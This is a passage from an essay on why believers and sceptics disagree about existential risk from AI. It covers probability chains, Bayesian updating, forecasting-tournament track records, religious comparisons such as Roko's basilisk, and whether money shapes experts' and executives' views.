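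The groups also differed over long chains of reasoning. If a catastrophe requires five steps, someone who gives each step a 75 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a 24 percent chance of catastrophe, while someone who gives each step 25 percent gets 0.1 percent. Moderate differences at each step can therefore produce a gap as large as the one in the study.

Many sceptics concluded that a story with so many steps must be unlikely. One concerned participant replied that survival also requires many things to go right. If it needed five successes, each with a 75 percent chance, we would have a 24 percent chance of surviving. Multiplying probabilities can't settle the argument until people agree on which outcome needs a special explanation.

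A person's starting probability also affects how far new evidence moves them. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1 percent and a believer at 25 percent, and both then see evidence that they consider five times as likely if AI is going to destroy us as if it isn't. By the rules of probability, each should multiply their odds by five, which moves the sceptic to about 0.5 percent and the believer to 62.5 percent. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to 62. To bring the sceptic up to 25 percent, the evidence would have to be over 300 times as likely if AI is going to destroy us as if it isn't.

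The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same probabilities can't go on disagreeing once their current beliefs and their rationality are common knowledge among them. Believers and sceptics plainly don't start with the same probabilities, and *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting points is doubtful in practice.

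### Has either view of the world done better since?

The sceptics assume that things change slowly, and this has led them to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks predictions from a 2022 tournament in which many of the same sceptics took part. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, while experts gave them 24.6 percent.

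But both groups had underestimated AI, and across all 38 questions with known answers they were about equally accurate. Both had expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, so change can also be slower than people expect. The more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about existential risk than the others, so we can't use a good record over three years to decide whom to believe about 2100.

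Experts were still cautious in 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those of AI company heads. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

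By the spring of 2026, superforecasters and experts on the same panel had come to almost agree about how powerful AI would become. Both groups gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society about twice as much as experts had.

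So people can change their minds about AI when events settle the question. The risk of catastrophe is harder to judge because there is no series of past cases to learn from. Still, the panel's experts think the risk depends on how fast AI progresses. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

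### Is fear of superintelligence a religion?

Some critics instead attribute the believers' confidence to something like religious faith. Floridi calls both camps "Churches" and gives the Singularitarians dogmas, and others have mocked the singularity as "the rapture of the nerds". The believers' ideas do resemble the Christian apocalypse, in which, as the scholar Robert Geraci summarises it, God overthrows the oppressors, makes a perfect new world and raises the righteous in purified bodies. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, hope for an end to suffering and death, sometimes by moving human minds into computers. People who fear AI expect something like the day of judgement, but with no paradise to follow. Both groups tell their listeners that time is short and that they must act.

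The oddest example is Roko's basilisk. In 2010 a member of the forum LessWrong with the username Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish people who had known it was possible and not helped to build it. It might torment simulated copies of those who had died before it existed. The argument badly frightened some readers. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned the subject, and the ban made it famous. Some members said the argument resembled what they had been taught in Sunday school. Others compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the stakes are infinite.

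Even if every believer had unconsciously borrowed the idea of doomsday from Christianity, that wouldn't make it false. Warnings about nuclear war also feature human sin, a coming fire and a call to repent, even though the missiles are real. None of the main arguments for danger from AI depend on Roko's basilisk either. Russell's argument about what happens to the things an objective leaves out would be no stronger or weaker if religion had inspired it.

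The origin of a belief does matter when the believer offers no reasons for it. If someone is certain of doom and can't say why, a religious upbringing may be the best explanation for that certainty, which we can then ignore. It is also fair to ask whether believers treat their view as a dogma that no evidence could shake. The concerned participants in the 2023 study did not, since they named events that would make them less worried, and several lowered their forecasts within two months. Yudkowsky first tried to bring superintelligence about as fast as possible and later called for a ban.

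Psychological explanations can be used against sceptics too. Yampolskiy cites the researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that some people reject the idea of superintelligence because the thought of a machine surpassing them hurts their pride. That may be true, but it does not refute LeCun's arguments, just as the basilisk does not refute Bostrom's.

### Who gains from which belief?

The same test applies to the charge that people exaggerate or play down the danger for money. In Field's survey, respondents from industry were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, and safety researchers, whose careers depend on the risks being real, were by far the least inclined. But fewer than twenty people from industry and fewer than a dozen safety researchers answered. People also choose their jobs partly because of what they already believe, so the pattern doesn't show that anyone's salary shaped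 their opinion.

How the heads of the leading AI companies behave doesn't show whether they believe their own estimates of the risk. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have all put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 10 to 25 percent, and all of them are still building AI as fast as they can. They may not mean what they say, but someone who sincerely believed those numbers might also carry on if he thought his rivals would build the same thing less carefully.

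We usually don't need to know an executive's motive. It matters when we have to take his word for something, and much less when we can check it. Anyone can work through the coffee-machine problem, and the answer is the same whoever is paying. But outsiders can't check the evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's assessment, so it matters a great deal in that case that the company was about to sell shares to the public.
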